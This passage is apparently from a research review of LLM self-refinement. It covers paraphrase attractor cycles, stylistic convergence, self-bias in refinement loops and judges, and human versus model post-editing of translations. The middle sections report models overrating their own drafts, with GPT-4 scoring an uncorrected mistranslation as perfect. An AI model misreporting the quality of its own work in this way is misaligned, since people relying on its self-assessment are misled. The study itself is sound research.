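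Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found that repeated paraphrasing returns to earlier versions. They had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds, using each paraphrase as the input for the next. In each round they generated ten candidates and kept the most probable. The texts soon began to alternate between two forms, so that each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds earlier more than the one just before it. Wang and colleagues call this alternation an attractor cycle. In the study of dynamical systems, an *attractor* is a state or loop that nearby starting points move toward when the same rule is applied repeatedly.

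To measure the cycle, they compared each text with the one two rounds before it. The periodicity $\tau$ is 1 minus the average of these distances. With $d$ for normalised edit distance, $y^{(t)}$ for the text after $t$ rounds and $n$ for the number of rounds:

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{d(y^{(3)}, y^{(1)}) + d(y^{(4)}, y^{(2)}) + \dots + d(y^{(n)}, y^{(n-2)})}{n-2}$$

A value of 1 means that every paraphrase exactly matches the one from two rounds earlier. For English sentences, the values included 0.60 for Llama3-70B, 0.71 for Mistral-7B, 0.72 for Llama3-8B, 0.81 for GPT-4o, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. So these models' paraphrases differed by 14% to 40% from those two rounds earlier, while a single direct paraphrase differs from its original by about 68%.

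The penalty formula, which penalizes changes to the text, cannot produce such a cycle, but a paraphrasing prompt can because it requires the text to change. Suppose a model's most probable wording of a sentence has a log-probability of −4, the second most probable has −4.5, and all others have −6 or less. When asked to reword the first, the model switches to the second, and when asked to reword the second, it switches back. One of Wang and colleagues' experiments supports this explanation. When they also showed the model the version before the current one and required the new text to differ from both, the cycle lengthened from two steps to three.

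The cycles are therefore evidence that models strongly prefer a few wordings, as the projection account requires, but not that a refiner would impose those wordings on a text it is allowed to leave unchanged.

Wang and colleagues also tested polishing, which is closer to refinement, on paragraphs. Its periodicity $\tau$ was 0.86, compared with 0.80 for paraphrasing paragraphs. They interpret this as the same two-step cycle, but $\tau$ alone cannot distinguish a cycle from a text that has stopped changing, which also matches its version from two rounds earlier and so gets a $\tau$ of 1. GPT-5.5's abstracts settled without lasting alternation, and polishing may often do the same.

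Their probability measurements also need careful interpretation. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token, so lower perplexity means more predictable text. Perplexity fell as paraphrasing continued, to about 1.19 for GPT-4o-mini on paragraphs, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.84. But this is the perplexity of each paraphrase *given the previous one*. It would fall if the texts became more probable in themselves, or if the model merely made smaller and more routine changes. Wang and colleagues observe that the models mostly swap synonyms after the first round, so the second explanation probably accounts for much of the decline. The target-text score is a better measure of the pull toward the model's own phrasing because it is calculated without the previous version.

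### Does the starting text stop mattering?

If the pull is strong enough, a text that goes through a model often enough should lose all trace of its origin. A theorem about learning gives one version of this idea. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved it in 2007, and Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, apply it to language models. Imagine a chain of people, each of whom learns a language from examples that the previous person produced. Each learner starts with the same prior $p(h)$, which gives the probability of every possible language $h$ before seeing any examples. The learner sees examples $d$, draws a language from the updated probabilities $p(h' \mid d)$, and produces examples for the next learner. If one learner's language follows the prior, so does the next learner's:

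$$\sum_h p(h) \sum_d p(d \mid h)\, p(h' \mid d) = \sum_d p(d)\, p(h' \mid d) = p(h')$$

The chain therefore stays at the prior once it reaches it. Under fairly general conditions, it approaches the prior from any starting language, so the first person's language eventually stops mattering.

Guo and colleagues repeatedly trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B on text that the models had generated, for ten generations, starting again from the original model each time. One of their measures was how systematically similar meanings took similar forms. When the starting text was ordinary, the score peaked at 0.47 and fell to 0.31. When the starting text was artificially regular, the score began at 0.52, peaked at 0.54 and fell to 0.33. The final scores were close despite the different starting texts. This is only an analogy for refinement, because the models learned from the text instead of revising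 it.

Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, explain why the result of repeated rewriting can depend on the starting sentence. They treat rewriting as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state, here a sentence, depends only on the current one. Once the chain enters certain sets of sentences, it never leaves. If there is only one such set and the chain does not cycle within it, every starting sentence leads to the same long-run distribution. If there are several, where the chain ends up depends on the starting sentence. Geng and colleagues note that language models are not guaranteed to have only one such set.

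In one experiment, four models rephrased the opening sentences of 450 books, film scripts and news articles over 50 successive rounds. When the models always chose the most probable next token, most sentences soon stopped changing or began to cycle through a few versions. With random sampling, they kept changing for longer. Whole paragraphs rarely repeated word for word within 50 rounds, although individual sentences within them often did. A longer text has more places where features of the draft can survive, which may be one reason why Qwen2.5-14B never brought DeepSeek-V3's stories down to its own level.

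Convergence also occurs when there is nothing to repair. In *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026), a model repeatedly modified a small program, and the researchers accepted every valid change, whether or not it improved the program. They ran 150 chains of 300 changes each. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different program structures, while random changes to the same programs produced about 143 on average. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the model's repetitiveness, because random changes replaced whole branches of a program while many of the prompts asked only for small modifications. But in one chain, the program alternated between the same two versions for most of the 300 changes, which small steps alone would not explain.

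The strength of the pull varied widely with the prompt and the model. The prompt "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to an average of 1.7 different structures over 300 changes, and "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" led to 140. Claude Sonnet 4 produced only one structure in its most repetitive chain, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225. A strong pull toward a few preferred forms is therefore common but not inevitable.

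### The refiner's own phrasing or a shared one?

"The refiner's own phrasing" could mean phrasing peculiar to one model or phrasing that most language models tend toward. Wang and colleagues favour the second reading and conclude that many models move toward the same statistical optimum. When they switched at random among four models during paraphrasing, the two-step cycle persisted. They also had Llama3-8B score other models' paraphrases and found that its perplexity on them fell from round to round as well.

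The second result is weaker evidence for shared preferences than it looks, because this perplexity also depends on the previous paraphrase. If GPT-4o changes the text less each round, its next version becomes easier for any model to predict, even one that would never produce GPT-4o's wording. The survival of the cycle is better evidence. When Geng and colleagues alternated between GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash, they similarly found that some sentences still recurred, though the chains produced many different ones.

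Other results suggest that models prefer different phrasings. Starting from "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We start with a prologue" and the original sentence, while Llama-3.1-8B alternated between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue". Llama's versions also changed the subject of the sentence, so a model's preference can change some of the meaning even when the prompt asks only for rephrasing.

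Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023) tested the question on a larger scale in *A Ship of Theseus*, a study of authorship. They trained classifiers to tell apart texts by people and by six language models, then had ChatGPT paraphrase texts the classifiers had not seen. The best classifier's F1 score for naming the original author (1 is perfect) fell from 0.77 to 0.33 after one paraphrase, a drop of 57%. Two more paraphrases lowered it only to 0.29. When they counted ChatGPT as the author of every paraphrase, the drop was only 7%.

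The errors were also specific to the paraphraser. The classifier mostly attributed ChatGPT's paraphrases to ChatGPT and the paraphrases by Google's PaLM2 to PaLM2. If the two models had pulled the texts toward a shared style, the classifier should have confused their paraphrases with each other. This is the clearest evidence that a rewriting model adds its own style to a text. But the models date from 2023, and the prompt asked for a paraphrase, which requires far more rewriting than refinement does.

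A classifier can often still identify which model wrote a draft after another model has rewritten it. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to recognise which of five chat models had written an answer, and it was right 97.1% of the time. They then had GPT-4o mini paraphrase all the answers and trained a new classifier on the paraphrases, which identified the original model 91.4% of the time. When GPT-4o mini instead summarised the answers in a paragraph, accuracy fell to 58.1%, still far above the 20% expected from guessing.

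The two studies seem to conflict, but their classifiers were trained on different texts. Tripto and colleagues trained theirs on the authors' unaltered texts, and paraphrasing moved the texts away from those patterns. Sun and colleagues trained theirs on the paraphrases, so it could use any difference that survived. A rewriting model can pull every text toward its own style and still leave the texts distinguishable. Similarly, Qwen2.5-14B's revisions of good and bad drafts both moved toward its own level but stayed 9 points apart. The surviving differences may be mostly in content. For example, one chat model gives longer explanations than another, and a paraphrase keeps them.

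Sun and colleagues also found signs of a shared style. They trained each classifier on answers from five of six models and tested it on the sixth. The classifier could only attribute answers to the five models in its training data. It attributed 82.8% of the answers by xAI's Grok to ChatGPT, and tended to do the same with Claude's and Gemini's. These three models' styles are distinct enough to recognise, but they have more in common with ChatGPT's than with one another's.

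There is a faint hint of the same thing in the abstracts that GPT-5.5 refined. In the first round, it changed abstracts from 2020 more than abstracts from 2025 (an edit distance of 0.076 against 0.059), and it took slightly longer to settle on a final version of the 2020 abstracts. Some researchers had probably polished their 2025 abstracts with other language models, which would have brought the text closer to what GPT-5.5 tends to write. This is only a possibility, because there were just 15 abstracts from 2020 and the way researchers write also changed over those five years.

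Shared training data could lead models to prefer the same wording. Sun and colleagues trained two different base models, Llama3.1-8B and Gemma2-9B, on the same set of conversations generated by ChatGPT. A classifier could tell the two models' outputs apart 96.5% of the time before this training and 59.8% afterwards, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When a model trained this way refines a draft, some of the phrasing that seems to be its own may come from ChatGPT.

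## Can a model judge its own draft?

A model revising its own draft can fix only the errors it finds. In some refinement loops, the model also judges whether the new version is better than the old one.

In *RefineBench*, giving LLaMA-3.1-70B-Instruct the full checklist raised its pass rate substantially, but only to about 48% after five turns. With feedback on what to fix, the rate reached 69.7%. Even with the criteria, the model had trouble identifying which ones its draft failed to meet.

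### Do refiners list the right errors?

The evaluate-first prompt makes a model write down the errors in a draft before revising it, so researchers can check the list. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues compared these lists with the errors that their automatic judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had marked in the same drafts. If the refiner lists $a$ errors, the judge lists $b$, and $m$ of them match, the agreement is

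$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{a+b}$$

which is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common.

| Refiner | Errors the refiner listed | Errors the judge listed | F1, same type | F1, same type and severity | F1, same type, severity and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,921 | 643 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2,084 | 734 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3,391 | 1,259 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
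| Qwen2.5-14B | 2,635 | 1,413 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1,868 | 1,454 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

DeepSeek-V3 listed 1,921 errors, about three times the judge's 643. Under the strictest criterion, about 76 of them matched errors on the judge's list, which is 4% of DeepSeek-V3's list and 12% of the judge's. The difference in length explains only part of the low F1 score. If DeepSeek-V3 had found all the errors the judge listed, its F1 would have been 0.50.

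The scores for type alone are strangely low. If two errors match whenever they are in the same document and have the same type, DeepSeek-V3's list, which is three times as long as the judge's, should match most of the judge's errors, but it matched only 27% of them. Either the two models used very different labels or the comparison was stricter than the paper describes.

The judge is also a language model and probably missed many errors, since the professional translators deducted far more points from the same drafts. So some of DeepSeek-V3's unmatched errors may be real. Tan and colleagues could settle this by comparing the refiners' lists with the translators' markings. It would also help to know how well two translators' lists match under the same criteria, because professional post-editors agree only loosely on which words to change.

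Some of the broad rewriting could come from poor diagnosis rather than a pull toward probable wording. A refiner that lists 1,921 problems and tries to fix them all will change many correct words. But DeepSeek-V3's automatic score rose about as much with this prompt as with the general one, so an accurate list was probably not necessary for much of the improvement.

### Self-bias in a refinement loop

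Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured what happens when a model's own scores control the loop. They define *self-bias* as the average difference between the score a model gives its text, $\hat\theta_i$, and the text's true quality, $\theta_i$:

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_i] - \theta_i\right)$$

A positive value means the model overrates its work. For translation, both scores run from 0 (perfect) down to −25. A minor error takes off 1 point and a major error takes off 5.

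In Xu and colleagues' loop, the feedback is a list of errors. The model also lists the errors in each revision, and keeps the revision only if it scores higher. They ran this for ten rounds on translations into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, languages in which the models of the time still made many mistakes. They mostly estimated true quality with BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a human one. For Yoruba, a graduate student also marked errors in 50 examples from each of three models, before and after the ten rounds.

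| Model | Human score, draft | Human score, round 10 | Model's own score, draft | Model's own score, round 10 | Self-bias, draft | Self-bias, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 | −15.1 | −6.92 | −0.52 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 | −21.9 | −2.61 | −0.03 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | −17.3 | −18.3 | −8.92 | −0.72 | 9.62 | 17.6 |

After ten rounds, GPT-4 rated its translations almost perfect, while the human rater still found the equivalent of three major errors in each. GPT-3.5's bias rose least, but only because its scores were already close to the maximum. Gemini's first bias figure should be about 8.4 if the scores beside it are right. One rater and 50 sentences are too few to rule out a small change in quality, but the models' own scores rose far more than that would justify.

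The same thing happened on a task where quality is easy to check. The models had to write a text containing about 30 given words, then list any they had left out. GPT-3.5 used every word in about 2% of its first drafts and about 20% of its drafts by the fifth round, after which it stopped improving. Its estimate of its own success rose much faster. Differences in taste can't explain this gap, because a word is either in the text or not.

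An example from the Yoruba translations shows how the loop goes wrong. In the human translation, a researcher says that the team has four-month-old mice that are no longer diabetic. GPT-4's first version was "At this point, we have four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". This version turns the animals' age into their number, mice into rats, and a recovery into an illness. Both GPT-4 and the human rater scored it −11.

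GPT-4's first revision was "Currently, we have four healthy rats that have developed diabetes," with "he added" changed to "he clarified". The human score fell to −12, while GPT-4's rose to −10. The second revision was "Presently, we have four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes," with "clarified" changed to "elaborated". The human score returned to −11, but GPT-4 gave this version 0, a perfect score. Each revision changed the opening word and the verb of speech but corrected none of the three mistakes.

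### Why choosing by score inflates the score

Keeping only higher-scoring revisions would increase the bias even if a model had no preference for its own style. Suppose the model's score for a draft is the true quality $q$ plus a scoring error $e$. If revisions leave $q$ about the same, a revision can get a higher score only through a larger $e$. Each accepted revision therefore makes the score less accurate, and the loop can continue until the model reports no mistakes in the draft.

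Xu and colleagues isolated this effect in an experiment without revision. Three open models each translated Yoruba sentences several times, scored the translations and kept the highest-scoring one. When LLaMA2-7B chose from 32 translations instead of producing one, its bias rose from 8.75 to 20.9. DeepSeekMoE's rose from 14.8 to 18.5 and Mixtral's from 12.4 to 18.5. Much of the growth in self-bias could therefore come from selecting texts by an unreliable score.

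Selection does not explain why GPT-4 overrated its first drafts by 8 points. Another experiment suggests that GPT-4 is not simply lenient toward all translations. In it, GPT-4 and Gemini rated 100 translations by a separate system, Madlad400-10b, lower than BLEURT did. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini then paraphrased these translations, and the bias rose for all three. Xu and colleagues say this is mainly because paraphrasing made the translations worse while the models scored them as better. The models may have favored their own wording or failed to detect the drop in quality.

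### Larger models and outside feedback

Self-bias was lower in larger models. On the Yoruba translations, LLaMA-2's self-bias levelled off after the fifth round in the 70-billion-parameter version but kept growing in the 7- and 13-billion versions.

Accurate outside feedback was more useful because it improved the translations themselves. Xu and colleagues replaced the model's own error list with one from InstructScore, an evaluation model with access to the human translation. This feedback gave the refining model each error's location, type and severity, but not the correct wording. BLEURT scores for translations by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini all rose over five rounds.

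In the mice example, GPT-4's first revision with outside feedback changed "rats" to "mice" and said the animals had recovered, not that they were ill. The human score rose from −11 to −2. The second revision restored the animals' age and scored −1. GPT-4 could evidently translate the Yoruba sentence more accurately than it first did, but it had not detected its own mistakes.

This is a best case for outside feedback, because InstructScore and BLEURT both compare a translation with a human one. Someone who already has a good human translation seldom needs a model to refine another one. The result shows that identifying errors well can lead to their correction, but not how they would be identified in ordinary use.

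### Do newer models still favour their own text?

Researchers still find self-preference in newer models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and this happened even with models whose answers were among the weakest.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked twelve models whether computer programs would pass certain tests, then compared the answers with the actual results. When its own programs had failed a test, GPT-5 wrongly predicted a pass 38% of the time, compared with an average of 1.9% for programs by unrelated models.

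A strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot, which would exaggerate the gap. To check this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with three other capable models, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still between 5 and 12 times as likely to wrongly pass its own program. The effect varies greatly between models, though. Qwen3-235B showed no self-preference on this task, and most of the twelve models showed little on simple instructions such as "no commas".

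GPT-5 may be favouring its programs because it misunderstands a problem in the same way when writing and judging a program, rather than because of how the programs are written. This would make errors especially hard to find in self-refinement, where the model that made them also has to recognise them.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, asked whether models are right to prefer their own answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others on mathematics, factual questions and programming. The models that solved more problems preferred their own answers more often, and they were usually right to. When only one of the two answers to a mathematics problem was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that choice was correct about 97% of the time.

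That figure is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems, because a model that always chose its own answer would also be right most of the time if it were much better at mathematics than its competitors. Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer in 86% of cases where that answer was wrong and the other was correct. Reasoning at length before choosing reduced such mistakes.

Even these mistakes need not be favouritism, since a model that can't solve a problem may accept anyone's wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for this by using models of similar ability as a baseline. On mathematics, the correction removed nearly 99% of the measured self-preference on average. Qwen2.5-72B's self-preference fell from 54% to 20%. On multiple-choice factual questions, however, seven of eleven models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

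For translation, the evidence points to a small self-preference effect. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, used judges from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each judge gave noticeably higher scores to its own company's models, but mostly because those models translated well. Once the researchers controlled for quality, only the Google judge showed a clear preference, and it was small. This method can only detect preferences that differ between judges, so it would miss a preference all three shared for phrasing typical of language models.

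In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between descriptions written by people and by the same five models, and found evidence that the models share a preference for model-written text. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time. Models preferred their own text by only a further 1.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin runs a company with a commercial interest in the question, but the data are public. The result fits earlier evidence that some of what looks like a refiner's own phrasing is common to many models.

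The experiment closest to refinement found no self-preference. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, collected 85 drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as a requirement to include a certain word. They used a program to confirm that a small edit would fix each draft, then offered the edit to the model that had written the draft and to a different model. The models that had written the drafts rejected 15% of the edits and the other models 20%, a difference that could be due to chance. The study tested only mid-range models and simple corrections, and it was too small to detect a difference below about 13 percentage points. Still, it suggests that models do not resist good corrections to their own drafts, and that they more likely have difficulty finding those corrections.

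### Does low perplexity explain the preference?

If models prefer text that they find probable, they would tend to prefer their own text even without recognising it. When judging revisions, such a model would favour the changes that the projection account predicts.

Wataoka and colleagues proposed the explanation in 2024, after finding that judges gave higher scores to low-perplexity text regardless of who wrote it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) adds some indirect support. According to Żatuchin's summary, rewriting both answers in one style reduced self-preference by a third to a half, so wording accounts for a good part of the bias.

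Later results suggest that perplexity is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which studied judges' preferences between answers in different languages, found a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference, so differences in perplexity would account for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference.

Pombal and colleagues tested more directly whether perplexity explains self-preference, using nine open models. If it does, the preference should disappear when a judge's own texts are compared with equally probable texts by others. Among the most probable quarter of texts, judges were still 1.48 times as likely to overlook a failure in their own programs as in others'. The ratio was 1.03 for medical answers and 0.94 for simple instructions, so judges showed little or no self-preference on those tasks. The ratio for programs depended more on whether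 the judge identified a program as its own. It was 1.88 when the judge did and 0.72 when it did not.

Perplexity also cannot explain why a label naming a text's author changes its score. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), models gave their own texts an average score of 5.16 when the texts were correctly labelled as theirs and 4.60 when they were labelled as another model's. The texts were the same, so their wording could not have caused the difference. After controlling for quality and each judge's strictness, the researchers found no significant self-preference in unlabelled texts.

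The evidence suggests that models overrate their own drafts for more than one reason. Familiar wording probably raises the scores a model gives for style or general quality. In code and mathematics, the model seems more likely to miss errors because it repeats the misunderstanding that caused them, since familiar wording should have little effect on whether a program works.

### Approving a rewrite and producing it

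Self-bias, a model's tendency to favor its own output, explains how a self-refinement loop can keep accepting fluent rewrites while the errors remain. That approval is partly justified, since professional translators also found DeepSeek-V3's revisions more fluent, but a more fluent revision is not necessarily more accurate.

But a biased score does not determine what the rewrites look like, since a model could make random changes and overrate every one. GPT-4's revisions of the mice sentence do not seem to move it much toward probable English, because "presently" is rarer than "currently", and "he elaborated" is rarer than "he added". GPT-4 may have assigned these words higher probabilities than a typical reader would expect, but Xu and colleagues did not measure this.

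The evidence for a pull toward probable wording comes from experiments by Tan and colleagues. Their loop passed every revision to the next round without checking whether the model rated it higher. The rise in the target-text score must therefore have come from the rewriting, not from bias in which revisions the model accepted.

In a loop with an acceptance step, the model's self-bias and the pull of its rewriting could reinforce each other. Researchers could test this by comparing the target-text scores of the revisions a model accepts with those of the revisions it rejects. If the accepted revisions were consistently more probable, the model's judgement would be adding to the pull of its rewriting. If there were no difference, self-bias would leave errors uncorrected without pushing the text toward the model's own phrasing.

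## How does refinement differ from human post-editing of translations?

On the repair account, a refiner is a kind of post-editor. Human post-editors usually change less of a draft than refiners do, but they also change a good deal of correct text. A model's needless edits are therefore evidence of a pull toward its own phrasing only if people make fewer of them on similar material.

### The post-editor's instructions

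Translation companies offer two levels of post-editing. In *light* post-editing, the editor makes the text accurate and understandable but leaves a clumsy sentence alone if its meaning is clear. *Full* post-editing should produce a text about as good as a professional translation written from scratch. At both levels, editors should keep as much of the draft as they can.

The linguists in *LangMark* had instructions for full post-editing. They were to compare the source with the machine translation, decide quickly which parts they could use, and make changes only "where necessary". But the finished text also had to "read as if written in the target language", so they had to reword sentences that were accurate but sounded translated. Under such instructions, minimal change means reusing the draft's words where possible while still correcting its style.

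Other instructions give editors more discretion. Wijesiri and colleagues analysed corrections by people for whom stylistic changes were optional. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, the editors had to make French translations of research abstracts "clear, understandable and acceptable" for a journal, and the instructions did not mention keeping changes to a minimum.

### Counting the edits

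Researchers often measure post-editing effort with HTER (human-targeted translation edit rate). This is the smallest number of edits that turns the draft into the post-edited text, per 100 words of the post-edited text:

$$\text{HTER} = 100 \times \frac{\text{insertions} + \text{deletions} + \text{substitutions} + \text{shifts}}{\text{words in the post-edited text}}$$

A shift moves a word or phrase to another place and counts as one edit, however long the phrase is.

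Correcting "The doctor did not arrived until the evening" takes one substitution in eight words, so the HTER is 12.5. In the polished sentence about hardness from Li and colleagues, the refiner moved "at high temperatures" to the end. That is one shift in nine words, so the HTER is 11.1. Only the verb correction was necessary, but the scores are almost the same because HTER measures the amount of editing regardless of whether it was needed.

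Without shifts, moving those three words would take three deletions and three insertions, giving a score of 67. The percentages of changed tokens that Tan and colleagues report for refiners are therefore only roughly comparable with HTER.

### How much people change, and why

In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, four people with a background in translation or linguistics ("translators" below) and 16 experts in language technology corrected abstracts from the experts' field. The experts edited about twice as much as the translators.

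| Translation system | HTER, translators | HTER, experts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 7.1 | 13.8 |
| Systran | 8.5 | 19.7 |
| eTranslation | 10.6 | 24.4 |

The researchers suggest that translators may follow the convention of making only necessary changes, or may lack the specialist knowledge to recognise errors. The detailed counts support both explanations. In the 24 translations that both groups edited, the experts changed a larger share of the wrong passages than the translators did, but they also changed more passages that were already correct (132 against 75).

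Changes to correct text are called *preferential* edits. They made up about 32% of the experts' changes and 25% of the translators'. Most did no harm, but 33 of the experts' preferential edits and 26 of the translators' introduced an error. The experts edited more than the translators but still produced better text. On a 100-point scale, the machine translations scored 61.7, the translators' versions 77.9 and the experts' versions 87.2. Many of the experts were probably correcting abstracts of their own papers, so they would have spotted errors of meaning easily.

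The amount of editing also depends on the kind of text. Wijesiri and colleagues measured how much human editors changed Google's English–Sinhala translations, using the same calculation as HTER. The score was 8 for news, 15 for Wikipedia articles and 25 for literature. They also sampled 30 edited segments of each kind of text. In news, editors mostly corrected punctuation and spelling. In Wikipedia articles, they changed style and also made corrections, such as to the spelling of foreign names. In literature, they changed the level of formality, replaced loanwords and reordered sentences, and no single type of edit dominated.

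They then had GPT-5.2 classify 200 edited segments from each kind of text. It attributed 49.5% of the literary edits and 48.0% of the Wikipedia edits to preference. Three native speakers checked 100 of the literary classifications and agreed with one another fairly well (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement).

These figures make the refiners in Tan and colleagues' study look less unusual. The models changed between 22% and 43% of the tokens when refining stories sentence by sentence, and the lower end of that range is close to the share people changed in literary Sinhala. But the Sinhala drafts may have needed more correction, which would make the same amount of editing easier to justify.

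Human editors may also correct real errors inconsistently. Wijesiri and colleagues removed the stylistic edits and complete retranslations from their literary training data and trained a model on the rest. The model still failed to improve on the drafts and did no better than one trained on a random sample of the same size. The researchers suspect that editors fix the same kind of error in conflicting ways. This evidence is indirect, but it is consistent with the finding that professional editors agree only loosely on which words to change.

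### Human drafts edited by people and by models

*Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* reports the largest comparison of human and model editors. It uses 960 English segments, from short sentences to whole paragraphs, taken from news, fiction, social media and transcribed speech. Professionals had translated them into 54 languages and regional varieties, and post-editors had then revised the translations. The researchers gave the unrevised translations to six open models from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Gemma 4 families, all with about 32 billion parameters or fewer. Each prompt included the source, the translation and the rest of the document, with an instruction to post-edit the translation "if necessary".

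The models changed between 87% and 99% of the segments, depending on the model and the kind of text, while people changed about half.

The researchers report that people changed 42.8% of all 51,840 segments and 52.2% of the 44,525 segments whose human draft passed a quality filter. The filter cannot explain the difference, because 52.2% of the smaller set is about 23,200 segments, which is more than 42.8% of the whole set (about 22,200). Most likely, 42.8% is the share that people left *unchanged*, which is what the accompanying chart shows. People would then have changed 57.2% of all segments and about 88% of those that failed the filter. That would make sense, since the filter removed the drafts that looked worst compared with the final versions.

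The share of segments changed varied across kinds of text in similar ways for people and models. People changed 41% of the social media segments, 59% of the fiction and 67% of the speech, while Gemma 4 31B changed 90%, 96% and nearly 100%.

The share of segments altered does not show how much each one changed, since a new comma counts as much as a complete rewrite. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?*, counted edits within segments, using the same collection of texts but with machine-translated Korean drafts. GPT-4o made about 21 edits per 100 words, GPT-4o-mini 24, Qwen2.5-32B 44 and Llama3-8B 48. Llama3-8B does not officially support Korean, so some of its edits may reflect poor Korean more than a tendency to rewrite. Kim and Kim prompted the models for an improved, fluent and natural translation and set no limit on changes.

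### Measuring how literal a translation is

In translation studies, the deliteralization hypothesis holds that translations become less literal as translators draft and revise them. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* tests this on models with an index of literality that combines six automatic measures. The researchers checked each measure on pairs of translations of English idioms, one literal and one idiomatic. For example, the French for "It is raining cats and dogs" had either cats and dogs or *des cordes* ("ropes"). Measures that more often scored the literal version higher received more weight in the index.

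| Measure | Literal version scored higher | Approximate weight |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity in meaning between the whole source and translation | 99% | 0.20 |
| Similarity of matched words, reduced if many words have no match | 98% | 0.20 |
| Similarity of matched words | 95% | 0.19 |
| Number of word matches relative to length | 90% | 0.17 |
| Shared grammatical relations | 75% | 0.12 |
| Shared sequence of parts of speech | 73% | 0.12 |

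With $h_i$ for the success rate in the second column and $x_i$ for the measure itself, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each language pair, the index is

$$\text{SLI} = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{h_i/0.5}}{\sum_j e^{h_j/0.5}}$$

A score near 1 means a very literal translation for that language pair, and a score near 0 a very free one.

The measures also agreed with human judgements of which of two French translations was more literal. The best measure, similarity in meaning, correlated at 0.59 with those judgements. But it is a risky measure of literality, because a translation that loses part of the meaning also scores lower. The researchers reduced this risk by excluding translations with poor quality scores, though a lower index can still reflect lost content as well as freer wording.

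### Do people and models revise different drafts?

People were slightly more likely to revise literal drafts, while the models were slightly more likely to revise freer ones. The correlation between the literalness index and whether a segment was changed was +0.03 for people and −0.07 to −0.11 for the models. The researchers conclude that models reverse the priorities of human editors.

These correlations are very small. Literality accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in what people revised and at most about 1.1% of the variation in what a model revised. The correlations are statistically significant mainly because the data include tens of thousands of segments.

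The models' correlations are also hard to interpret because the models left so few segments alone. For a yes-or-no outcome such as this,

$$r = \frac{M_{\text{changed}} - M_{\text{kept}}}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where the two $M$ terms are the average literality of changed and kept segments, $s$ is the standard deviation of literality and $p$ is the share of segments changed. When it reasoned before answering, Qwen3-8B changed 98.3% of the segments and had a correlation of −0.105. The segments it kept must therefore have been about 0.8 standard deviations more literal than the rest. For people, the gap was only 0.06 standard deviations, in the opposite direction.

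The segments that Qwen3-8B kept were thus unusually literal, but there were only 660 of them. Of these, 79% came from social media, compared with 53% of all the segments the model edited or kept. A post may be little more than a name or a hashtag, which has an obvious literal translation and nothing to reword. If many of the 660 were like this, the correlation would be weak evidence about the model's preferences in ordinary sentences. Repeating the calculation on segments of similar length would test this.

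### Did the models pull the drafts toward their own translations?

The models also translated every segment from scratch, so their edited drafts can be compared with their own translations. The table shows this comparison for five models, all of which reasoned before answering. The quality score comes from MetricX-24, an automatic metric that runs from 0 (best) to 25 (worst). The unedited human drafts scored 3.02 for quality and 0.582 for literality.

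| Model | Quality, own translation | Quality, edited human draft | Literality, own translation | Literality, edited human draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.14 | 3.51 | 0.617 | 0.592 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.25 | 3.38 | 0.611 | 0.589 |
| OLMo-3-32B | 10.52 | 5.07 | 0.603 | 0.592 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.74 | 3.05 | 0.603 | 0.590 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.32 | 2.76 | 0.594 | 0.590 |

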